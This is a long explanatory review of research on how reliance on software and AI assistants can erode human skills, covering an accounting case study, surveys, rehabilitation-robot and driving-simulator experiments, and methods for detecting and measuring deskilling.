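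The company had software that did all this and filled in the tax forms. In 2015, managers replaced it with a general accounting system that left most of the work to the accountants, who found they could no longer do it. According to the 2018 paper, the company had used the software for more than a decade. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account and puts the period at seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

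The loss stayed hidden because the software was reliable. Before 2008, the tax office often queried unclear reports, and an accountant who didn't understand the figures would have struggled to reply. The software made such queries rare and supplied answers to the likely ones, which one accountant recalled simply pasting in.

The accountants had little need to explain the figures, so they put less effort into understanding them. The vendor updated the software whenever tax law changed, and one accountant stopped paying attention during training because the software would handle the new rules. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. Eventually they were sending reports to the tax office without examining them, though they were legally responsible for the contents.

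Managers had no reason to worry either, since the work was faster and the reports were correct. They had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, but they only encouraged the rest to attend outside training and never assessed their skills.

The problem stayed hidden even when the company decided to replace the software. The accountants asked for features in the new system, but they couldn't list everything the old one had done. The company rejected what someone had called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. The accountant responsible for the rules left soon afterwards.

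Clients and the tax office then began asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had allocated the differences for two years, and the company had to call in consultants from the old software's vendor. When the department head asked one accountant where the numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant could say only that they came from the software's report.

The accountants did recover by working backwards from the old software's reports, studying the regulations and writing manuals, and managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, though one now spent most of her time on a task that had once been a minor part of her job.

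### What one company can establish

This single case is good evidence that people can lose the ability to do a task while software does it correctly for years, without them or their managers noticing. It also shows some early signs to look for, such as staff who no longer check reports or can't explain them.

This case can't show how common such losses are. The researchers came across it by chance during a broader study of automation, and they would not have written about a company whose accountants had managed well. The 2018 paper also cites a study by Sayed that found no loss of skill among users of company-wide planning software.

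The evidence also comes from a few people's memories. The 2018 paper relies mainly on three people who had used both systems, and the later one identifies four who had experienced the loss. Nobody tested them before, during or after. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that the accountants had forgotten several routine tasks, but one of the three could not have forgotten this work because she had never done it by hand. Tax law had also changed since 2008, so even an accountant who remembered everything from that time would have had to learn some new rules.

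Other long-used tools have had better results. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. That result is reassuring about general mental decline, but healthier people may be more likely to take up technology. It is also weak evidence about particular skills, since someone with an excellent memory can still forget how to allocate depreciation.

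### What workers say about effort

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 real uses and reported, for each one, whether they had thought critically and how much effort six kinds of thinking had taken compared with working without AI.

The workers reported some critical thinking in 59% of the examples. For every kind of thinking, they reported less effort with AI in most cases, from 79% for understanding and organising information down to 55% for evaluating it. They reported extra effort most often for evaluation, in 16% of cases, compared with 5% for understanding. Many said they now spent less time finding information or writing, but more time checking the AI's answers and fitting them to the task. A lawyer, for example, had to verify the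 laws that ChatGPT found for a case because it tended to make things up.

Lee and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more with a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds. The researchers don't claim that confidence caused the difference.

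Less effort does not necessarily mean less skill. Lee and colleagues point out that people might do the same thinking with better support, hand some of it to the AI, or think less. Some participants also seemed to confuse an easier task with easier critical thinking. Saving an hour of searching might weaken a worker's search skills, or it might leave the skills she needs intact. The survey can't distinguish these cases because nobody did any of the tasks without AI.

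### Fear of losing skills

Pollsters have asked health workers more directly about skill loss. In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report*, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses in the United States said they were concerned about "deskilling" from over-reliance on AI. Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses for the report in March 2026. With samples this small, the difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

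Lenharo describes these doctors and nurses as worried about losing their own skills, but they may have been thinking of other people's. The question was "How concerned are you about deskilling?", and a doctor could say she was concerned while thinking only of her trainees. Among patients, who presumably had no clinical skills to lose, 68% were also concerned. eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* describes a survey in which 70% of doctors were very or somewhat concerned about skill loss among the students and residents now in training.

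The level of concern also varies by survey. In the survey eMarketer describes, 88% of doctors were at least mildly apprehensive about losing skills to AI. In another, reported by Diagnostic Imaging, 39% of respondents expressed concern about over-reliance and lost skills. Surveys of the same people can produce very different figures depending on whether they count mild apprehension.

Few of these doctors can have been describing a decline they had watched over several years. In Wolters Kluwer's survey a year earlier, 43% of doctors said they had never used AI at work, and by 2026 only 9% said so. Their concern is better read as a prediction. It might be a good one, since doctors know which parts of their work need practice, but 77% of doctors being concerned doesn't mean that any of them has got worse. Finding that out requires measuring unaided work, as the Polish colonoscopy study did.

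### Whether people notice their own decline

People who use an assistant may find it hard to tell that they are losing a skill. An accountant with good software still does accounts every day and gets them right, so she has little reason to doubt her own skill, whereas someone who stops speaking a language knows she is out of practice.

Students in the Turkish school trial didn't notice that the plain chatbot had lowered their exam scores, and those with the hint-giving tutor overrated their own results. The researchers had assigned classes at random, so the groups with AI are unlikely to have started with more overconfident students.

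Experts might judge themselves more accurately than these students did, because an expert who is losing a skill can remember how she used to work, while a student can't see how much she would have learned without the chatbot. The accountant remembered doing depreciation by hand, but while the software was running she had no occasion to check whether she still could.

Some people sense that help has a downside, like the chess players who had the help button but said they would rather train without tips in future. That preference doesn't show, though, that they knew how much less they had learned.

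Practice may also give people false confidence. Seven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, but they handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. The researchers suspect that the training covers only a few familiar failures. They didn't ask the pilots to rate their own skill, so it is unknown whether those seven expected to do better.

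None of these studies asked experienced workers to rate their skills and also tested them without AI help, both before and after years of using an assistant. Regular unaided tests would give workers better evidence of their ability than memory does. Without such tests, a worker's confidence could stay high while her ability falls. Lee and colleagues found that confident people reported more critical thinking, but did not measure their ability. An overconfident worker might therefore check the AI's output as often as ever but catch fewer of its mistakes.

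## Tests of assistance designed to preserve skill

If an assistant's help makes people less able, changing the help should change the size of the loss. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same task and randomly varying only the amount or form of help. If one group later does worse unaided, the difference in help is the likely cause. The shock of losing the assistant is a less likely explanation, because every group loses one. In two such experiments, the hint-giving maths tutor and the rationed chess help left people more able than answers on request did, though the tutor was also more accurate.

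An assistant that does less harm to skill than another may still do some. To find out whether a design preserves skill completely, researchers also need a group that practises with no help.

### The assist-as-needed rule

An assist-as-needed robot gives only the help a task requires. Emken and colleagues turned this principle into an optimisation problem, in which the robot's force on the next step minimises

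J = ½(x − x*)² + ½λR²

Here x is the height of the person's step, x* is the target height, R is the robot's force and λ sets how heavily that force counts. The first term makes the robot help when steps miss the target, and the second penalises it for helping. In simulations, a very small λ produced a robot that corrected errors strongly and never reduced its help, while a large λ allowed large errors.

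Apart from a term for the size of the impairment, the solution has the same form as the rule for human effort:

R(i+1) = f_R·R(i) − G·e(i)

G sets how strongly the robot responds to an error, e. When there is no error, the robot keeps only a fraction f_R of its previous force. That fraction depends on the person's own forgetting factor, f_H, and on the stiffness of the leg, K:

f_R = f_H / (1 + λK²)

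For any positive λ, f_R is smaller than f_H, so the robot reduces its force faster than the person reduces their effort. In an earlier experiment with ten people, f_H averaged 0.76 and K averaged 3 newtons per centimetre. With λ at 0.1, this gives an f_R of 0.76/1.9, or 0.40.

If the error stayed at zero for five steps, the person's effort would fall to about 25% of its starting level, but the robot's force would fall to 1%. In practice, errors would return as the robot withdrew, and the person would have to work harder to correct them. If f_R were 0.90 instead, the robot would still supply 59% of its original force after five steps, and the person would have much less reason to take over.

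### The test on healthy walkers

The robot imitated an impairment by pushing one leg upward, with a force that peaked at about 6% of body weight, and helped by cancelling part of that push. Patients may have trouble lifting a leg, but imitating that with a downward push could have tripped people.

Ten healthy adults first learned to walk against the robot's upward push without help. They then walked normally for 100 steps to erase what they had learned, and faced the push again with the robot's help. Occasionally, the robot suddenly stopped pushing. People who had learned to press down against the push would briefly step too low, and the size of this *after-effect* measured how much they had learned.

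| Version of the rule | People | The robot's help | After-effect, compared with practising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | Fell, but never to zero | Slightly smaller, possibly by chance |
| Ignored normal variation in step height | 10 | Fell to zero for everyone | No significant difference |
| f_R set to 0.90 | 4 | Settled at 62% to 117% of the push | Significantly smaller |

The basic version kept helping partly because nobody steps to exactly the same height every time, and the robot treated this variation as error. The second version largely ignored differences of up to about 4 centimetres either way.

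The third version provides the causal evidence. Emken and colleagues changed one number in the controller, and people learned much less. But for three of the four people, the robot cancelled at least 88% of the push, which left them very little to learn. They may have slacked, or they may have lost the chance to practise. The researchers measured step height and the robot's force but not muscle activity, so they couldn't tell which happened.

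Even the successful version only matched practising alone, but with it people made much smaller errors when the push began, which matters if a large error could cause a fall. Emken and colleagues think assist-as-needed may be the wrong choice where errors are harmless, because people adapt more slowly when they meet the full difficulty only gradually. The robot had also created the impairment itself, so its controller had the exact size of the push, which it wouldn't have in a clinic.

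The experiment didn't measure retention on a later day, and it didn't test patients, whose rehabilitation takes months rather than tens of steps. Emken and colleagues ask whether the same equations would work if i counted training sessions instead of steps, but had no data to answer that.

Some evidence from patients suggests that a forgetting factor increases effort. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer report that the stroke patients who had let a robot lift their arm worked harder once researchers added this factor to its controller, and their movements became only slightly less accurate. Evidence about recovery is weaker. In one study of an arm robot, patients gained more when the help adapted to their performance, but the researchers compared them with records of earlier patients. For walking, Hornby found that newer control methods produced no extra benefit to mobility in trials.

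A robot that waits for the patient to start a movement can also fail to keep them working. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer warn that a patient may push just hard enough to trigger the help and then let the robot finish the movement. A chatbot that requires an attempt before it helps could have the same problem, because a student can type anything to get past the requirement.

### Steering people towards situations they can learn from

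Assist-as-needed robots respond to errors, but an assistant could also lead people into situations where practice would be especially useful. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried this with driving. They started from ordinary shared control, in which a computer blends its steering, accelerating and braking with the driver's. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the computer's share. Shared control can hide mistakes from drivers, since one who turns too late may still get round the bend smoothly and conclude that the turn was fine.

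Proximal State Nudging estimates how much a person could gain from practising in each situation, such as a certain position on a racetrack at a certain speed. It uses the difference

expected reward with help − expected reward without help

where the reward measures how well the task goes. The system scales this difference to a number φ between 0 and 1. On an easy straight, φ is low because the driver does well either way. It is also low in a situation so bad that help makes no difference. The highest values come in between, where the driver can succeed with help but not yet alone. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called this range the *zone of proximal development*.

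The system uses φ in two ways. It compares several possible paths ahead and chooses the one with the best combination of φ and reward, and it reduces its help where φ is high:

α′ = α(1 − φ)

If α is 0.6 and φ is 0.8, α′ is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, so the driver supplies 88% of the control instead of 40%. If φ is only 0.1, α′ is 0.54 and the help hardly changes.

φ measures how much the computer improves the result, which may not match how much the driver can learn. A very capable computer might rescue a beginner from a skid that the beginner could not learn to control that day. The system would then give the skid a high φ and withdraw help where the beginner most needed it.

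Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method on simulated learners landing a spacecraft. Learners trained with it later landed better unaided than those trained with any of the other methods, including practice alone. They also crashed much less during training than those that practised alone. But the simulated learners were algorithms, which may not learn as people do.

### The driving studies

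The researchers then recruited 60 people, mostly university students, to use a driving simulator. Half of them raced round a track and half practised parallel parking. For each task, ten people practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with ordinary shared control at an α of 0.8, and ten alone. Everyone drove unaided before and after the practice.

In racing, people who had practised with Proximal State Nudging improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as those who had practised with ordinary shared control. They also had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as people who practised alone. In parking, the largest difference came when people had to park from an angle they hadn't practised, where the gain was more than seven times that from ordinary shared control. From the familiar angle, most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

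A sevenfold gain can still be small, because the ratio depends heavily on how little the other group gained. If ordinary shared control had saved people half a second, a sevenfold gain would be only three and a half seconds. With ten people in a group, one or two unusual drivers could also change the ratio a lot.

People who practised without assistance still improved their lap times the most, and the researchers had told everyone to drive as fast as they could. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that these people concentrated on speed and neglected other parts of good driving. The Proximal State Nudging group's larger improvements in smoothness and in similarity to an expert's driving support this explanation. In racing, then, the method made practice much safer but improved speed less than unassisted practice did. In parking, ordinary shared control was even safer than Proximal State Nudging.

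The studies can't show which part of the method helped because, compared with ordinary shared control, it both gave people less help in some places and steered them towards different situations. Lowering α everywhere might have worked just as well. Another group given ordinary shared control with the same average amount of help would have tested this.

The system also didn't adapt to each driver's progress, because Srivastava and colleagues estimated φ beforehand from other novices and kept it fixed, reasoning that people learn slowly compared with a one-hour session. They didn't test retention on a later day. They say in their subtitle that they aim to reduce "skill atrophy", but the participants were mostly improving, so the results concern learning shortfalls rather than skill loss.

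### Telling people how much they rely on AI

An assistant could also leave all its help available and show people how they are using it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 704 adults in the UK. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then solved six without help. For the practice problems, most had a chatbot that gave guidance by default and the full answer if they explicitly asked for it.

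After each practice problem, some participants saw a short summary of how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice about their own understanding. The summary didn't include advice to ask for less help. Other participants had a points system. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked for guidance or nothing, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Another group had both.

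| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues compared the two groups that got feedback with the two AI groups that didn't. Feedback lowered requests for full answers by about 5 percentage points and raised unaided scores by about 5 points. The evidence for the higher scores is borderline. The increase was statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned, but the usual confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to about 11 points.

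Feedback did not raise scores above those of people who had practised without AI, so at best it removed a deficit. The two feedback groups together averaged between 65% and 66%, compared with 65% for the group without AI.

It isn't clear that there was a deficit to remove. The AI-only group scored about 3 points below the group without AI, which could easily be chance. The true effect could be anything from a 10-point deficit to a 5-point advantage, a range that includes the 6-point gap in Liu and colleagues' better-controlled fraction experiment.

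If the harm really was smaller this time, one reason may be that the chatbot gave full answers only when asked. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for one, whereas 61% of the chatbot users in Liu and colleagues' experiment said they had used it mainly to get answers. Maier and colleagues think having to ask discouraged people. They had also told participants in advance that the test would be unaided, and they showed everyone the correct solution after each practice problem. Either could have helped people learn, and the experiment had no group whose chatbot gave full answers by default.

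It is also uncertain how feedback raised the scores. The request rate fell by 5 percentage points, which is less than half a request per person over nine problems. The gain on the test was about a third of a problem per person, which seems a lot for so little extra practice. Perhaps the summaries also made people pay more attention to the method. About as many people asked for at least one full answer with feedback as without it, but with feedback, those who had just asked for one were less likely to ask again on the next problem (56% compared with 70%).

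The points system made people use the chatbot less overall, but it didn't significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores. The points had no cash value, so a stronger incentive might work better. When Wu and colleagues charged money for hints, the higher price halved the number of requests.

### What it costs to withhold help

Designs that make people do more of the work usually take longer. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote hints for incorrect solutions to programming assignments. Some had to write a hint before seeing one from AI, then write another, and they spent more time on the activity than the other students. The extra time may be worthwhile in a course, but an employer with a deadline might reasonably refuse to pay for it. The extra time also makes a design's benefits harder to judge, because people who spend longer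 on a task may learn more for that reason alone.

Withholding answers can also frustrate learners. *When Scaffolding Breaks* (Myung, Lim and colleagues, 2025) studied 13- and 14-year-olds in South Korea who were learning to write in English. For six weeks of lessons, a chatbot guided them through each sentence step by step instead of giving direct answers. In a sample of 15 pupils, those with low or middling exam scores expressed annoyance or confusion about 12 times per writing session, compared with about 4 times for the strongest pupils. Some weaker pupils kept replying "I don't know".

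Useless hints annoyed even strong pupils. One pupil asked for the English word for "peak" and got an indirect clue. Nobody can work out an unknown foreign word by reasoning alone, so withholding it gave the pupil little useful practice.

The guidance also taught weaker pupils little that they could later reproduce. In class, 86% of the sentences they built with the chatbot were grammatical. In an exam on the same topic two or three weeks later, they correctly reproduced only 14% of their sentences, while the strongest pupils reproduced 66% of theirs. Part of the gap between the two groups was inevitable, because Myung and colleagues had sorted pupils by their scores on that exam. The study also had no group that got direct answers, so it can't show whether direct answers would have taught weaker pupils more or annoyed them less.

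Some novices don't know how to act on a hint. Fan describes a semester-long trial that gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback on their work. Students who got specific directions had nearly three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only questions to reflect on. Students who got both revised most often. Revising isn't the same as learning, but a student who doesn't know how to respond to a question gets little practice from it.

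Too little help can make people give up. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer quote a stroke patient who asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" Students can also get the answer elsewhere. Maier and colleagues cite research in which students got around a teaching assistant's restrictions when an unrestricted one was available.

Help that stops partway through a set of problems may avoid some of these harms. Pankiewicz and Baker (2024), in *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance*, gave programming students hints from GPT-4 when their code failed to compile, but only for the first half of the problems in each module. These students reported less confusion and frustration than students who never had hints. Once the hints stopped, they did better on five of the six most common types of error. No students got complete corrections, so the study can't show whether students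 learned more from hints than they would have from answers.

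## How to detect and measure skill loss

People's ratings of their own ability are unreliable, so an organisation that wants to know whether its staff are losing a skill has to test them without the assistant. It has to run the first test before introducing the assistant, because it can't measure that baseline later.

### A measurement plan

1. Define the skill by the part of the work that the assistant will take over. "Flying" would have been too broad for Casner and colleagues' pilots, who steered well by hand but struggled to navigate without the computer. A software company might ask whether a programmer can find and fix a fault in unfamiliar code within half an hour, using the documentation but no chatbot.
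2. Test everyone unaided before anyone gets the assistant, under the same conditions as the later tests. Fan analysed records of 181 university students who scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so Fan couldn't attribute the gap to AI.
3. Keep a comparison group without the assistant, chosen at random if possible. An organisation that plans to give everyone the assistant can still draw lots for who gets it first.
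4. Test both groups unaided again after a period of use, with fresh questions of the same difficulty. The people marking the answers shouldn't know which group they came from.
5. Repeat the test after a delay, and decide beforehand whether people will keep the assistant in the meantime. If they keep it, the later test can show whether a loss is growing. If they give it up, the test can show whether they recover.
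6. Include a new task that needs the same skill, such as a kind of fault the programmers haven't practised on. Otherwise people may do well just by remembering earlier answers.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The first two rounds of testing give four average scores, which combine into one estimate:

effect = (change in unaided performance among users) − (change in unaided performance among comparable non-users)

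Suppose a law firm gives half of its contract reviewers an AI assistant and plants problems in some contracts to see how many the reviewers find.

| Group | Unaided test, before | At work, first month | At work, sixth month | Unaided test, after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With assistant | 78% | 88% (assisted) | 93% (assisted) | 72% |
| Without assistant | 77% | 77% | 80% | 81% |

The estimated effect is (72 − 78) − (81 − 77), or −10 percentage points. The users' unaided scores fell by six points, which is a skill loss. The effect is larger than that because the non-users gained four points, perhaps from experience or from having taken a similar test before. The firm's ordinary records would show only that the users had improved from 88% to 93%.

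Such gains can be large enough to hide a loss. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, the 75 people who never used the assistant, most of whom didn't have one, improved from 2.03 to 3.86 correctly placed objects a minute in about an hour. Applying the formula to the randomly assigned groups gives an effect of 1.32 − 1.95, or −0.63 objects a minute, for cheap help and −0.29 for expensive help. All the groups improved, so these negative effects are learning shortfalls, though the evidence for them was weak.

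The formula assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. Random assignment makes that likely. If managers choose who gets the assistant, two or three rounds of testing before adoption can at least show whether the groups' scores were already changing at different rates.

### What trials and usage logs observe

Fan uses K for a person's unaided capability, Y for their immediate output, Z for the help assigned to them (such as answers, hints or feedback on an attempt), and A for the mental work they actually do.

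People with the same Z can differ in A and learn different amounts, even if they hand in identical work. Fan treats A as a profile because someone might plan and check an essay but have a chatbot draft it.

| | Controlled trial | Usage log |
|---|---|---|
| Help assigned (Z) | Researchers set it, ideally at random | Shows the settings in use, which people may have chosen themselves |
| Mental work done (A) | Partly visible in recordings and messages | Rough signs only, such as the type of request |
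| Immediate output (Y) | Yes | Yes, apart from later changes made elsewhere |
| Unaided capability (K) | Yes, if researchers test it | No |

A trial that randomises Z can show that hints teach more than answers do, but not that they work by making people think more.

Performance with an assistant is a poor measure of unaided skill. Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle phase to predict their performance in the final, unaided phase. On average, the predictions were 0.22 objects a minute too high for people who had used the assistant and 0.15 too low for everyone else.

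Fan proposes connecting usage to skill by linking people's chatbot conversations, with their consent, to their results on unaided tests of the same topics. The software that reads the conversations would have to identify who did tasks such as planning and checking, which is difficult. In a pilot on a related problem, Fan tried to use the main verb in each work task's description to classify the kind of thinking the task requires. Two people who read the full descriptions agreed well with each other (0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement with the verb method was only 0.49.

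Researchers also need to check that the software's ratings vary among people using the same tool. If it rates everyone with a hint-giving tutor as doing most of the work and everyone with a plain chatbot as doing little, its ratings only show which tool each person used.

### Separating ability from effort

Paying for correct answers makes it less likely that a low score on an unaided test reflects low effort. Wu and colleagues raised their payment for each solved puzzle from 15 to 18 cents in the final phase. Researchers can also offer both AI users and non-users a larger bonus on a second version of the test. If the gap between their scores then closes, much of it was probably due to a difference in effort.

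Speed can also help distinguish lost skill from low effort. People who have lost some ability but are still trying often slow down, while people who have stopped trying tend to rush. In the puzzle experiment, the people who had cheap help were slower than the others and about as accurate, which looks more like missed practice than low effort.

Researchers can lose this clue if they combine speed and accuracy into one score, as the puzzle experiment did with correctly placed objects per minute. A random order of six objects puts one in the right place on average, so someone who submitted a random order every ten seconds would score 6 a minute, far above the 3.86 that non-users averaged at the end. Wu and colleagues excluded one person for answering randomly, but milder carelessness could still raise a score.

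Effort during practice is also worth measuring, since it may explain why people learned less. Researchers measure it with proxies, which are better for walking than for mental work.

| Proxy | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle activity | When and how strongly particular muscles work | A muscle may be working at the wrong moment or against the robot |
| Oxygen use | Energy used by the whole body | Small changes in one part of the movement barely show |
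| Skipping | Giving up on a problem | Misses half-hearted attempts, and people also skip what they can't do |
| Time on task | How long someone spends | Skill shortens it and distraction lengthens it |
| Requests for answers | Work handed to the assistant | Doesn't show how much someone thought before or after asking |

Oxygen use is a good measure for detecting a large drop in overall effort, but a much worse one for detecting whether a patient has stopped swinging the leg. Hornby puts leg swing at 10% of the total energy used, so a patient who put half as much energy into the swing would lower the total by only about 5%.

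More assistance doesn't always reduce energy use. In *A transition point*, a study of an exoskeleton that removes energy from the walker's movement, moderate assistance lowered energy use by 3.4% compared with normal walking, but high assistance raised it by 5.7%. A therapist therefore can't tell from oxygen use how much of the useful work a patient is doing.

Muscle recordings can show whether the muscles that swing the leg are active at the right time. But measures of muscle activity and oxygen use can give different results, as they did in Fenuta and Hicks's study, so both are worth recording.

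None of the mental proxies measures thinking directly. Skipping is the easiest to interpret, but it can be too rare to be useful, as it was in Liu and colleagues' better-controlled fraction experiment. Time on task is more sensitive, but researchers need to know whether the person was working. Wu and colleagues excluded 14 of 150 participants for repeatedly leaving the puzzle screen.

Counting requests for help doesn't seem to be enough, since in the puzzle experiment only the time people worked before asking was linked to their gains. Even that measure is rough, because Wu and colleagues counted all of a person's time as independent work if they never asked for help, even if they were daydreaming. As a result, 75 of the 124 participants scored 100%.

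Requests for full answers are still a useful warning sign, especially if they become more frequent. But fewer requests don't necessarily mean people do better than they would without AI, as the feedback experiment by Maier and colleagues illustrates.

### How many cases a study needs

Small studies can easily miss a serious loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors lose skills after using AI, the Polish colonoscopy study, in which the detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A hospital that wanted to detect a fall of that size could use a standard formula:

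n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of colonoscopies in each period, and p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after. The constant 7.85 gives 80% power, which is the chance of a significant result if the fall is real, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. So n is 7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.0036, or about 820 colonoscopies per period.

The Polish study had fewer colonoscopies than this in both periods, which would give it about 75% power at best. Planning a new study around the same fall is optimistic, because the first significant result on a question often overstates the effect. If the real fall were three percentage points, the hospital would need about 3,400 colonoscopies in each period.

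Adding a comparison group increases the number of colonoscopies needed, because the change in that group's rate is also uncertain. If the comparison doctors' rate stayed at 28.4%, detecting a six-point effect with the difference formula would take about 1,700 colonoscopies per group in each period, or 6,800 in total.

These figures also assume that every colonoscopy is an independent piece of evidence, but colonoscopies cluster by doctor. Permanent differences between doctors do little harm if the same doctors do the same share of the work in both periods. The problem is that each doctor's rate may also rise or fall for reasons of their own, such as a new schedule or a bad month, and this affects all of that doctor's colonoscopies together. The usual correction multiplies n by

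1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of colonoscopies per doctor in each period and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from these personal ups and downs.

For a study with 19 doctors and no comparison group, a ρ of 0.01 would raise the number of colonoscopies needed per period from 820 to about 1,430, and a ρ of 0.02 would raise it to about 5,900. The number rises because each extra colonoscopy by the same doctor adds less new information. If ρ is above about 0.023, no number of colonoscopies by 19 doctors would be enough. Recruiting more doctors is therefore usually better than collecting more cases from each. These values of ρ are illustrative, and a hospital should estimate its own from past records.

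In the Norwegian study, Pedersen and colleagues planned for too few colonoscopies. They wanted 80% power to detect a rise from 30% to 35% in each of their two experience groups, and calculated that each group needed 688 colonoscopies per phase. The formula above gives about 1,370. With 688, the power would have been only about 50%. They later raised their overall target by about a fifth, which was still not enough.

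Their results also show why measurements of skill should account for each doctor's share of the work. The less experienced doctors' combined detection rate was 4.4 points higher after the AI than before it, but this rise came from a change in who was doing the work. In the last phase, three of the seven did very few colonoscopies, and all three had rates below 30%. If every doctor had kept their first-phase share of the work, the combined rate would have fallen slightly, from 31.9% to 30.1%. Some of the individual rates rest on as few as 14 colonoscopies, so this fall isn't evidence of a loss of skill.

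Detecting effects on learning may require even larger studies. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations when linking everyday AI use to test results, which implies samples in the thousands. Everyday use varies more than use in a trial, and errors in classifying it make real relationships look weaker.

### Scheduled unaided work

An organisation can also build unaided tests into normal work and continue them after the study ends. In their letter about the Polish study, van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI turned off.

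The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has adopted part of this idea. Its position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), recommends monitoring performance measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after AI is introduced. It also says that hospitals might need a period without the AI to see clearly how it affects doctors, and might consider withdrawing it if it does harm. The recommendation had 92% support in a vote of experts, but it does not set a testing schedule or a threshold for concern.

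How often to review skill depends partly on how many cases a person handles. At the Polish doctors' pace of about 34 colonoscopies without AI in three months, a doctor whose true detection rate was still 28.4% would fall below 22.4% by chance in about one of every five quarters. Over a year, with 136 colonoscopies, this would happen only about 6% of the time. A hospital could reasonably review its doctors as a group every quarter but judge individuals over a year or more.

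Rarely used skills need a different approach, because waiting for enough real cases could take years. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* cites flight simulators and the practice of encouraging pilots to log a minimum number of manual flying hours. Those hours don't exercise every skill, though, so a schedule should cover each one that people would need if the assistant failed.

Turning off an assistant may put patients or customers at risk. For colonoscopy, the size of that risk is unclear. Budzyń and colleagues note in their reply to the letters that several randomised trials found that AI improved detection, while many observational studies found no benefit. Where the benefit is well established, tests on recorded or simulated cases are safer, though watching a video doesn't test how well a doctor handles the camera.

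The person can also commit to an answer before seeing the assistant's. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* describes a protocol in which a radiologist and an AI read the same image independently, and their results are then compared. The hospital gets a record of the radiologist's own judgement, and the patient still benefits from the AI. But a radiologist who knows the AI will check the image may look less carefully than one working alone, so some tests without any backup are still necessary.

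Testing also gives people practice, which is good for the staff but can make the results misleading. If a company tests the same 50 of its 1,000 employees every month, those 50 may keep a skill that the others are losing. The company can check for this by giving some of the others their first test much later and comparing the two groups' scores. Using new questions each time also helps, though people still get used to the format.

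Finally, the organisation has to decide how large a fall should prompt action. Di Santi and Florida propose a drift rate:

drift rate = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between the tests

They treat any value below zero as a sign of deterioration. That threshold is far too sensitive for individuals, because about half of people whose ability hadn't changed would score lower the second time. It also can't reveal a learning shortfall, because detecting one requires a comparison group.

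If each test score has a standard error of 4 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5.7 points. An organisation that acts only on falls of at least 9 points will wrongly flag about 6% of people whose ability is unchanged, and will miss half of those who have lost 9 points. A sensible compromise is to retest people after a smaller fall and retrain them only if the second result is also low. Some jobs also need a fixed minimum score, because a doctor who was barely competent to begin with could become incompetent after losing only a few points.

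The consequences individuals face will affect how well the results reflect their everyday ability. Fan argues that students should be able to opt out without penalty, that their teachers shouldn't control the data, and that nobody should use the classifications for high-stakes decisions about a student. A hospital can't go quite that far, since it has to act if a doctor has become unsafe. But if people can lose their jobs over one poor score, they will prepare specially for each test, and the hospital will learn little about how they would cope on an ordinary day when the AI fails.

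## Attributing a loss when nothing malfunctioned

Suppose a hospital's radiologists read scans with a correctly functioning AI for six months, and their average score without the AI falls from 80% to 70%. Because the software has no fault, the hospital has to look for the cause by comparing people.

### Rival explanations

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Different cases or people | The same radiologists on equally difficult scans | They still score lower |
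| Ageing | Radiologists of similar age who worked without the AI | Their scores held up |
| Fatigue | A test after days off and a test at the end of a shift | Scores are just as low after days off |
| A brief reaction to losing the AI | A second unaided test some days later, with no practice in between | Scores stay low |
| Lower effort | The same test with and without a bonus for correct answers | The bonus makes no difference |
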